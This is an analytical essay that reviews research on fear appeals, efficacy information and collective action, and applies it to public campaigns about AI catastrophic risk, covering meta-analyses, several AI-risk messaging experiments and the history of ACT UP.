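A nurse may do nothing about a danger because she thinks it is remote or because it already frightens her, and a campaigner cannot tell which from her inaction. A more vivid or credible account of the danger might persuade her to act if she thinks it is remote, but according to Witte's model, it would make her avoid the issue even more if she is already frightened.

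A second poster makes the same claim, then asks her to call her representative before Thursday's vote on a bill requiring independent safety tests for the most powerful AI models. It gives the phone number. She can easily make a two-minute call, so her self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is harder to achieve, because she has to believe that the tests would catch a dangerous model, that companies would obey the law, and that her call would help. The last belief depends on collective efficacy, since her call is unlikely to change the vote unless many other people call too.

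Campaigners face a trade-off between requests that people feel able to carry out and requests that people believe would work. Most people feel able to share a post, but few will believe that it prevents a catastrophe. A worldwide halt to AI development might prevent one, but no individual can bring it about alone. A very small request may even make the threat less believable, since people do not normally respond to mortal danger by doing something so minor. The most promising requests are probably those in the middle, such as a call about a bill that has a real chance of passing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, which also favors a single call over a standing commitment.

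*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* applies Witte's model to lawmakers. The model predicts that lawmakers who think the danger is severe but doubt that regulation can work will put off a decision or make speeches instead. The essay also suggests that a global moratorium attracts many people in the field because it seems to be the only immediate solution that would work. These are plausible guesses, but the essay is theoretical and presents no data on lawmakers or campaigners.

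### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover most of the evidence. Witte and Mike Allen published one in 2000. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used the strictest criteria for including studies, while Tannenbaum and colleagues collected the most data. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated self-efficacy from response efficacy more carefully than earlier reviewers had.

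| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Results (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 24 studies of intentions and 12 of behaviour, for response efficacy | Response efficacy information: 0.34 on intentions, 0.26 on behaviour |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies, all of behaviour | High fear with high efficacy, against low efficacy: 0.31 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Frightening messages overall: 0.29; with an efficacy statement: 0.43 |
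| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Frightening messages overall: 0.31; with response efficacy information: 0.35; without it: 0.18 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. A randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two largest reviews agree closely, but they are not independent. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and the later one, by Bigsby and Albarracín, reused just over half of the earlier one's sample.

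Reviewers disagree about what happens when a frightening message lacks an efficacy statement. Witte and Allen concluded that strong fear with weak efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Peters and colleagues concluded that a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without an efficacy statement did less good than those with one, but did not backfire. Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired.

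According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and at least seven replies followed. Among health bodies, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. That is the right way to test Witte's model, but only six studies qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so they had far more data, but a change of opinion could count as a success. *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (Medical Xpress, 2015) notes that many of the studies also compared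 more frightening content with less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones.

Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 17 comparisons in which a frightening message cast doubt on its own advice, and found a positive average effect of 0.23. For messages that called the advice difficult to follow, the average was 0.09, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Some individual experiments do appear to show a backfire. Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) told some people that condoms prevent HIV infection, and others that infection is possible even with a condom. A more frightening message raised intentions in the first group (0.76) and slightly lowered them in the second (−0.19), but with only 30 people in each comparison, the negative result could easily be chance.

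On this evidence, a frightening message without efficacy information usually does less good than one with it, and seldom does harm. But most of the evidence concerns health, and it may make a bare warning about AI look better than it is. Readers of a tetanus leaflet already know that vaccines work, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Witte and Allen noted that people rely on past experience and existing beliefs when a message leaves this out. On AI, many people have no such belief, or believe, like the truck driver, that they can do nothing. So a bare warning about AI may work more like a health message that presents its advice as useless than like one that gives no advice.

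### What kind of efficacy helps

In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, telling people that an action would work made fear appeals more effective, but telling them that they were able to do it (self-efficacy information) made no difference. The average effect was 0.29 with self-efficacy information and 0.31 without it. Taken at face value, this would mean that the AI poster should focus on why the bill would help and leave out how easy the call is.

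There is too little evidence for that. Only one experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' set, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied the two kinds of efficacy information separately and measured intentions or behaviour. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for that experiment, more frightening messages worked best with no efficacy information (1.42), almost as well with both kinds (1.22), and not at all with self-efficacy information alone (−0.11). No theory of fear appeals predicts that pattern, and with 40 people in each comparison it may be mostly noise.

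Telling people they can do something doesn't necessarily convince them. In 2014 Paschal Sheeran and colleagues pooled studies that had succeeded in changing people's beliefs about their efficacy. Raising response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.38, based on eight studies. Raising both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98, based on seven. Not all of these studies used fear appeals, but they suggest that self-efficacy matters when people actually feel it. The Yale map may have worked for this reason, since it let students plan the visit instead of assuring them that it would be easy. After the 2015 review, Albarracín similarly recommended training people in the necessary skills over using fear alone.

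### From personal health to public causes

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health. The average effect was 0.06 for the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, against 0.55 for cancer. This should worry anyone who hopes to use fear for a public cause, but it does not prove that the effect was small because the causes were public. Messages about dental hygiene (0.10) and driving (0.13) had effects almost as small, and both concern people's own safety.

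A few small experiments have varied who is in danger. In one by Powell (1965), a stronger threat to the listener's family improved men's attitudes (0.84), a stronger threat to the nation had no effect (0.01), and a stronger threat to the listener himself worsened them (−0.52). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern is real, the nurse might respond more to a danger to her children than to one facing humanity, even though a danger to humanity also threatens her children.

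People's existing fear may matter too. In 2009 Muthusamy and colleagues tested frightening messages about HIV in Namibia, where the disease was common and people already feared it. The effect was −0.20 without an efficacy message and 0.08 with one, so extra fear achieved little in either case. Another warning may also add little for Americans who already tell pollsters they are very concerned about AI.

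*Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, looked directly at collective action. It independently varied how frightening a climate message was and whether it included a specific efficacy message. The level of fear made no overall difference. The efficacy message did not significantly raise intentions to act alone, for example by saving energy at home, but it did raise intentions to act with others, for example by joining a protest. The thesis presents these findings as support for Witte's model, but they support the part about efficacy much better than the part about fear. They also concern only intentions, and it is much easier to intend to join a protest than to join one.

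Fear may also make people more critical of a proposed solution. In a 2001 experiment by Meijnders and colleagues on environmental risks, a more frightening message helped when the arguments for the recommended action were strong (0.47) and hurt when they were weak (−0.27). A second experiment found no such difference (0.47 and 0.46). If the first result is real, a weak proposal for making AI safe may appeal less to frightened people than to calm ones.

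### Gloom in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on warnings about a public danger. The experiment tested 11 short exercises and messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a literary passage. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and each page they completed paid for a real tree.

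The gloomy, frightening message increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any of the alternatives. But it reduced the number of trees they worked to earn, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

The tree result should be read cautiously because the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, and people who had spent more time on the survey may have had less patience for number-checking. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other exercises appeared to help. One of the five told people how many others shared their concern about the climate. Before the adjustment, it had not increased belief, policy support or sharing, and it had reduced tree planting. That is discouraging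 for anyone who hopes that correcting pluralistic ignorance will be enough to make people act.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have made planting a few trees feel futile. That would be fear control or something close to it. But they did not test the message with and without a workable request, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a better request would have prevented the drop. An exercise about the effectiveness of collective action raised policy support among people with at least a modest belief in climate change. All the effects on policy support were small. The most effective exercise, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, raised it by 2.6 points out of 100.

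The fall in policy support is probably the most relevant result for AI, since most people doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely. A gloomy message could turn some of them against safety rules they would otherwise accept. But climate change had been a partisan issue in many countries for decades, and sceptics may have recognised the message as coming from their political opponents. AI has less of that history, and only tests on AI messages can show whether they also reduce support.

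More sharing might still help a campaign by showing worried people that they are not alone, but it can also distort the warning. Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass information about nuclear power or food additives along chains of eight. The accounts grew more negative along the chain, especially those about nuclear power, and showing the original balanced text to people further down the chain did not undo this.

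People may also share frightening messages less than they say they will. *When Fear Backfires* (Cheung-Blunden and Zhou, 2025) reports that emotionality reduced the online sharing of threatening messages, and that what people intended to share differed from what they actually shared. Vlasceanu and colleagues asked only about willingness to share, so their 12.1% may overstate how much people would share a gloomy message.

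## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Experiments on warnings about dental health, tetanus and climate change can only suggest how people will react to warnings about AI. Several researchers have now tested AI messages directly, and two of their results seem to conflict. In one test, Americans ranked messages about existential risk last. In another, a frightening article about AI catastrophe made Americans more worried and more willing to support a pause.

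### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 people in an online survey.

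The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Respondents did this 15 times with different sets, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Having to choose kept respondents from calling every message compelling.

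Jobs was the top theme on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The scores show only how the 18 messages compare with each other, so the top message could still get nobody to act, and the bottom one could work very well. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, and they relied on respondents' guesses about what would move them without checking whether anybody acted.

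Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the overall result for its theme. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A single strong or weak sentence could likewise have raised or lowered the result for existential risk.

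Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but a ranking can only show that it is less effective than other themes. They campaign on AI risk, and after an earlier survey they had already chosen jobs and relationships as promising themes. They also want to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. But they chose the wording, and the finding would be more convincing if a team with no strategy to defend replicated it.

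Their own evidence also complicates the explanation that people reject extinction messages because they avoid thoughts of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Jobs may be a weaker theme than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

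### A frightening article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it escaped human control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

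The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". But readers found the fearful article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

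All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the differences between them were not significant. Support was highest after the hopeful article, whose readers were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits the evidence that warnings are more effective when people believe the proposed response will work. But the fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in AI development.

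Johanna also asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The fearful and hopeful articles both raised these intentions only slightly.

The main weakness is that Johanna used only one article for each emotion. The fearful article may have worked because it had a vivid example or a clear explanation that the others lacked. A commenter raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Johanna summarised the results. Ruling it out would require testing several fearful and several hopeful articles. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference between reading an article about catastrophe and reading nothing is more reliable, because it held for all three articles.

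### Doomsday reading and a book talk

Three smaller studies measured people's views before and after a warning, or relied on people's own reports of whether it had changed their minds. None compared the results with those of people who had received no warning.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little effect. To check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Of the 100, 97 passed a reading test.

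After receiving an AI risk message, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They also seemed less confident that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is the central fear in the AI risk argument.

The result about testing calls for some caution because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn gloomier answers. If the drop is real, campaigners who use a frightening message to win support for mandatory safety tests may also weaken people's faith in those tests.

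*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed a much less typical group, the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

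When they arrived, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, at 50.5% on average. When they left, the average was 56.9%. Most people's answers did not change, but 29 of the 35 that did went up. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So the talk may have worked mainly by telling people something new, in which case a second talk would do less. But people who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not much like the general public. The attendees also answered the same questions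 again about an hour later, with the speaker's view fresh in their minds, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports the largest changes but has the weakest design. He gave each of 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives, one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked people to judge how much the text had changed their views, and he offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", so the answer he hoped for was obvious. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four texts were not significant.

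### Warnings given to AI experts

Newcomers may change their minds partly because they have no settled view to defend. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested four texts on people who were more likely to have one. He surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly gave each of them one of these:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why AI might pursue the wrong aims;
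- a warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, as a comparison.

The experts' views hardly changed. They shifted slightly towards more concern, but Field could not distinguish the shift from chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text, which was probably too few to detect a modest effect.

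The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and Field suggests that experts respond better to warnings backed by an expert than to alarming scenarios. That is plausible, but the texts differed in many ways besides who wrote them. To test whether the author matters, a researcher would have to give people the same text under different names.

Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. This is the idea that almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Those who knew the term well were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. He suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. And in the Forecasting Research Institute's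 study, well-informed sceptics hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object even to extinction warnings that work, because they think talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines about existential risks, five about present harms or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

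The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

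People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. Taken literally, the impact ratings mean that human extinction would be about as serious as job losses or misinformation. Scope insensitivity might explain these ratings, but many people may simply have chosen a number near the top of the scale for both.

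These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people from caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each danger separately and could call all of them serious, while lawmakers and journalists have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

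### Job losses, with and without a date

Two larger experiments suggest that messages about job losses change what people want from government only in a general way, even though jobs came first in the ranking.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to do something about automation and AI. The other participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised demand for action by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But support for particular policies, such as regulation or redistribution, rose only a little, and by similar amounts whichever statement people had read.

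Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI taking jobs when they are told it will happen sooner. According to ScienceBlog, they surveyed 2,440 Americans in March 2024. Some read that AI able to replace large numbers of workers would arrive in 2026, others in 2030 and others in 2060, while a control group read no forecast. The abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that the forecasts overall increased concern about unemployment but did not raise support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Shorter timelines generally made no difference. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says a closer date made people slightly more worried, so any effect was small.

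This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create urgency by publicising short timelines. But according to ScienceBlog, most participants did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. If they did not believe the date, the experiment did not test how they would feel about a danger they expected in two years. The experiment was also about jobs, and people might respond differently to a date for losing control of AI.

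### From willingness to signatures

Unlike the other researchers, Battiston and colleagues gave participants a way to act. Participants could choose one of three petitions about AI and automation, and at the end of the survey they received a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but about 3% did.

Some of that gap may come from the inconvenience of leaving a survey to sign something in public, so it doesn't prove that the rest were insincere. A petition signed by 3% of a whole country would also be very large. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat stated intentions as a forecast of behaviour, especially since signing an online petition is one of the easiest political acts.

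The statements did not help much either, and reading an optimistic or balanced one lowered people's willingness to sign by about three points. Battiston and colleagues suggest this is one reason politicians avoid the subject. Their discussion paper has not been peer reviewed, and the petitions concerned the economy, so a petition about extinction might do better or worse.

The table compares the main results. A dash means that the main findings include no result of that kind.

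| Study | Perceived risk | Policy support | Stated intention | Observed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | – | – | Jobs ranked first as a reason to act, existential risk last | – |
| Johanna | Up, most after the fearful article | Regulation up after all three articles; pause up most after the fearful one | Slightly up after the fearful and hopeful articles | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential risk up; no consistent change for present harms | – | – | – |
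| Hou and colleagues | View of AI's effect on society worse; loss of control unclear | – | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | Average estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Agreement on global priority up from 93% to 96% | – | – |
| Wilson | 79% said they were more concerned | About 80% said they were more supportive | – | – |
| Field | No clear change | – | – | – |
| Menon and Zhang | Worry about jobs up; date made little difference | No change | – | – |
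| Battiston and colleagues | – | Demand for action up 6.7 points after the pessimistic statement | About 43% willing to sign a petition | About 3% signed |

### Why the two results do not conflict

A message can rank last against other messages and still win more support than no message at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 people in 100 support a bill on AI safety, but 56 would support it after reading an article about extinction and 60 after reading one about jobs. An experimenter who compared the extinction article with no article, as Johanna did, would conclude that it increases support. A pollster who asked people to choose between the two messages, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, might well find that a large majority choose the one about jobs.

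The two studies also differed in what they measured and how much they told people. Johanna measured opinions after a whole article, which had room to explain how a catastrophe might happen. Trippenbach and colleagues gave people about a sentence and asked what would make them act. A bare sentence about extinction may sound absurd to someone who would take a full explanation seriously. It is also possible that fear changes what people think about AI without changing what they do, in which case a good result on opinion and a poor one on action would both be accurate.

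Neither study can show which theme would help a real campaign more. Johanna's study had no article about jobs, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group. A better test would randomly assign people to a message about jobs, children or extinction, or to no message, then ask them all to take the same action and count how many did. With only about 3% of people acting, the test would need many thousands of participants to detect a difference.

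It would also need to follow participants for longer. In most of these studies, people answered within minutes of reading, and in the Harvard study, within about an hour. If a short article raised concern permanently, three years of public warnings should have increased the share of people who worry about losing control of AI, but the polls show no clear rise. The effect may fade, or reassuring news may cancel it out. Or perhaps most people never read the articles because, unlike participants in experiments, they aren't paid to finish them.

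## How worry becomes collective action

Far more people told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition on AI and automation than actually signed one. Some of those who didn't sign may have wanted the petition to succeed but expected it to do just as well without them, which was almost certainly true of any one signature.

### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group can fail to get something all its members want because each of them leaves the work to the rest. Suppose 10,000 people would each gain $500 from a new safety law. Volunteering for the campaign costs a person $50 in time and fares, and each volunteer raises the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000. If everyone volunteers, the law is certain to pass and each person ends up $450 better off. But volunteering raises a person's own expected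 gain from the law by only five cents, far less than the $50 it costs them.

But a single volunteer raises her own expected gain by only five cents ($500 ÷ 10,000), and volunteering costs her $50. She is better off staying home whatever the others do, because if the law passes, it will protect her too. Everyone else can reason the same way, so nobody volunteers and the law fails. Economists call someone a free rider if they enjoy a shared benefit without helping to provide it. These people face the same problem as the two AI companies in a race, except that there are thousands of them.

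A more frightening danger adds little to what one person gains by joining a campaign. Suppose the nurse puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty, would value escaping it at $10 million, and could remove one part in 100 million of the danger by joining. Joining is worth half a cent to her. If she became convinced that the catastrophe was otherwise certain, joining would be worth ten cents.

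Joining is worth far more to her if she cares about other people. Half a cent for each of eight billion people comes to $40 million. Even if she gave each stranger only a millionth of the weight she gives herself, joining would be worth about $40 to her. So a campaign against extinction could in principle escape the free-rider problem by appealing to concern for others. But scope insensitivity may keep most people from feeling how much those billions of others add.

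Olson thought that large groups have to compel people to contribute or offer them selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive, such as insurance for trade union members. This view assumes, according to In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach*, that people act together only if each expects to gain more than he gives up. Yet people march for causes that offer them no such reward, and some risk arrest.

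### Organisation, opportunity and recruitment

By the 1970s, many sociologists no longer believed that injustice explained protest, according to *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008). Nearly every society has plenty of injustice, so it cannot explain why protest breaks out in one place and not another.

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that the difference lies in resources such as money, staff and organisation, an approach known as resource mobilisation. Paid staff keep working when volunteers would rather leave it to somebody else. They can also make it easier to take part by hiring buses and telling people when to turn up. Opponents can organise too. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed it had raised $140 million by the spring of 2026, according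 to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Doug McAdam thought this account gave too much credit to outside money. In his 1982 study of the American civil rights movement, he found that much of that money arrived after the protests had begun. He put more weight on political opportunity, meaning changes that make those in power easier to influence. The decline of cotton farming had weakened the old order in the South, and politicians now needed the votes of Black Americans who had moved north. Churches and colleges supplied leaders and meeting places. People also had to start seeing their situation as unjust and believing they could change it together, a shift McAdam called cognitive liberation.

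Political opportunities are often easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. In late 2026, for example, candidates who had campaigned against data centres were winning major races, while the president opposed binding rules on AI. A historian could later cite either fact to explain why a movement for AI safety succeeded or failed.

Many people join a movement because a friend asks them. The invitation makes free riding awkward and assures them that they won't be there alone. *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (Jasper and Poulsen, 1995) surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters. Fewer of the animal rights protesters than the anti-nuclear protesters gave family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for taking part. Many had instead joined after a moral shock, such as a photograph of an animal in a laboratory, that outraged them enough to seek out a movement in which they knew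 nobody.

The survey covered only people who had joined, so it cannot show how many saw the same pictures and did nothing. *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* (Wrenn, 2013) reviewed the research and questioned how well the tactic works. Wrenn's later study, *Shocked or Satiated?*, found that violent images traumatised experienced activists more than they motivated them. The AI risk argument has no such photograph, though the suicides connected with chatbots come closer, and they give people a company to blame.

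### Injustice, efficacy and identity

Psychologists have mostly asked what distinguishes people who take part in collective action from those who don't. Van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 samples to test three answers: perceived injustice (the sense that others are treating one's group unfairly), efficacy (the belief that the group can change things), and identity (how strongly a person feels attached to the group).

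They reported medium correlations between collective action and each of the three motives (injustice, efficacy and identity). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and by convention 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. People who identified more strongly with their group also tended to have stronger feelings of injustice and efficacy. A nurse who thinks of herself first as a nurse will take a cut in nurses' pay more personally, and may have more faith in what nurses can do together.

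Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. The results supported the model, and they added a fourth motive, morality. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates what people intended to do from what they did.

| Motive | 2008, all measures | 2021, intentions | 2021, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
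| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Morality | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The correlations in the behaviour column matter most to a campaigner, and they are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that injustice statistically accounts for about 6% of the differences in what people did. The correlation for morality did not drop in the same way, but its figure for behaviour is based on only ten results. If that figure holds up, it could be useful to campaigners on AI, because a person doesn't have to belong to a mistreated group to believe that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives.

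Correlations also don't show whether the motive or the action came first. Marching may itself make people feel angrier and closer to their fellow marchers. Van Zomeren and colleagues found correlations of about the same size in studies that altered the motive or followed people over time, which is some evidence that motives lead to action. But the later analysis had only six to nine results of that kind for each motive.

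### Anger at somebody and fear of something

In the 2008 analysis, collective action was more strongly correlated with how people felt about an injustice than with what they thought about it. The correlation was 0.49 for measures of anger, resentment or dissatisfaction and 0.31 for other measures of injustice. Van Zomeren and colleagues explain that anger on behalf of a group prepares people to confront whoever is responsible.

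This may explain why anger at a company usually predicts protest better than fear of a diffuse danger. An angry person already has someone to address and something to demand, while a frightened person wants to be safe and may find safety, or at least feel safer, by moving house or turning off the news. Anger may also weaken the free-rider problem. Someone who wants to tell a company what she thinks of it isn't satisfied to hear that others have done so, but someone who only wants the danger gone can leave the work to others.

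The meta-analyses did not compare anger with fear, however, so the case for anger rests partly on this kind of reasoning. Anger also has drawbacks. In Lerner's experiment, angry people judged risks to be lower than fearful people did, so a campaign that makes people angry may leave them less worried about the danger. In a later book, Jasper also classed anger with fear as a reflex emotion, which appears and subsides quickly, as Anne Nassauer notes in a review. A movement that lasts for years needs longer-lasting attachments, such as loyalty to comrades or a moral principle.

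People's sense of injustice and their belief that they could bring about change together predicted collective action better when their group's disadvantage came from a particular event or decision than when it was built into society. Van Zomeren and colleagues give the example of residents who learn of plans to build a wind farm near their homes. Plans for a data centre would be very similar, but human extinction would give no group a special grievance of this kind.

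### How ACT UP turned grief into anger

American AIDS activism shows that frightened people can act together, which complicates the view that fear paralyses people and anger moves them. In *Moving Politics* (2009), the sociologist Deborah Gould traces the rise and fall of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, whose Chicago group she had belonged to. In the first years of the epidemic, lesbians and gay men were frightened and grieving, but they looked after the sick, lobbied politicians and held candlelit vigils. Gould told Gary Kinsman, in *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, that pride in their community encouraged this work, while shame and the fear of further rejection kept it respectable.

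By late 1986 AIDS had killed almost 20,000 people. President Reagan had not made a single policy speech about it, and officials were considering compulsory tests and even quarantine. Much of this had gone on for some time without prompting street protests. Gould thinks that a Supreme Court ruling in June 1986, Bowers v. Hardwick, changed the mood. The court upheld a Georgia law against homosexual sodomy, and many gay people concluded that the government that was letting them die did not regard them as full citizens. In September a group in San Francisco began holding sit-ins. ACT UP started in New York the following March, and at its height the movement had more than 80 such groups across the country.

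The ruling was a moral shock, but the people it shocked already shared newspapers, organisations and friends. ACT UP then deliberately used chants and rituals to teach its members to turn grief into anger, and to see the government as the one that should be ashamed. One member, Jon Greenberg, recalled that everyone was still afraid before a risky protest, but "we used it to propel us into further action". Another, Charles King, stood sobbing at the back of his first meeting. "At last there was something I could do," he said later. Both men had a response that they believed in and could carry out, which is what frightened people need according to Witte's model.

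Members also enjoyed themselves. Gould describes meetings full of jokes and flirting, and many people felt they belonged somewhere for the first time. These pleasures worked as selective incentives, although no one had planned them that way. A man who stayed at home would still benefit from any new drug ACT UP won, but he would miss out on the company. Jim Eigo stayed after walking into a meeting by mistake in November 1987, while looking for a forum about the Bowers ruling on another floor.

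The timing of ACT UP's growth and decline doesn't fit well with theories of political opportunity. The group grew when the government seemed most hostile, and it lost support in the early 1990s, when many gay people thought that society was about to accept them and that confrontation might prevent this. A hostile government may provoke people who are already organised and have little left to lose.

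Gould thinks that despair probably did more damage. As members learned how many different people had the disease, they saw how much it would take to save them all. They still won victories, such as getting the federal government to widen its definition of AIDS to cover illnesses that were killing women and poor people with HIV, but their friends kept dying. ACT UP had depended on hope and anger, and members found it almost impossible to admit to each other that they had lost hope. Some began to see help for one group of patients as a loss for another. Some accused white gay men of caring only about themselves, while others accused women and people of colour of building a movement on dying men's graves. The Chicago group ended in January 1995.

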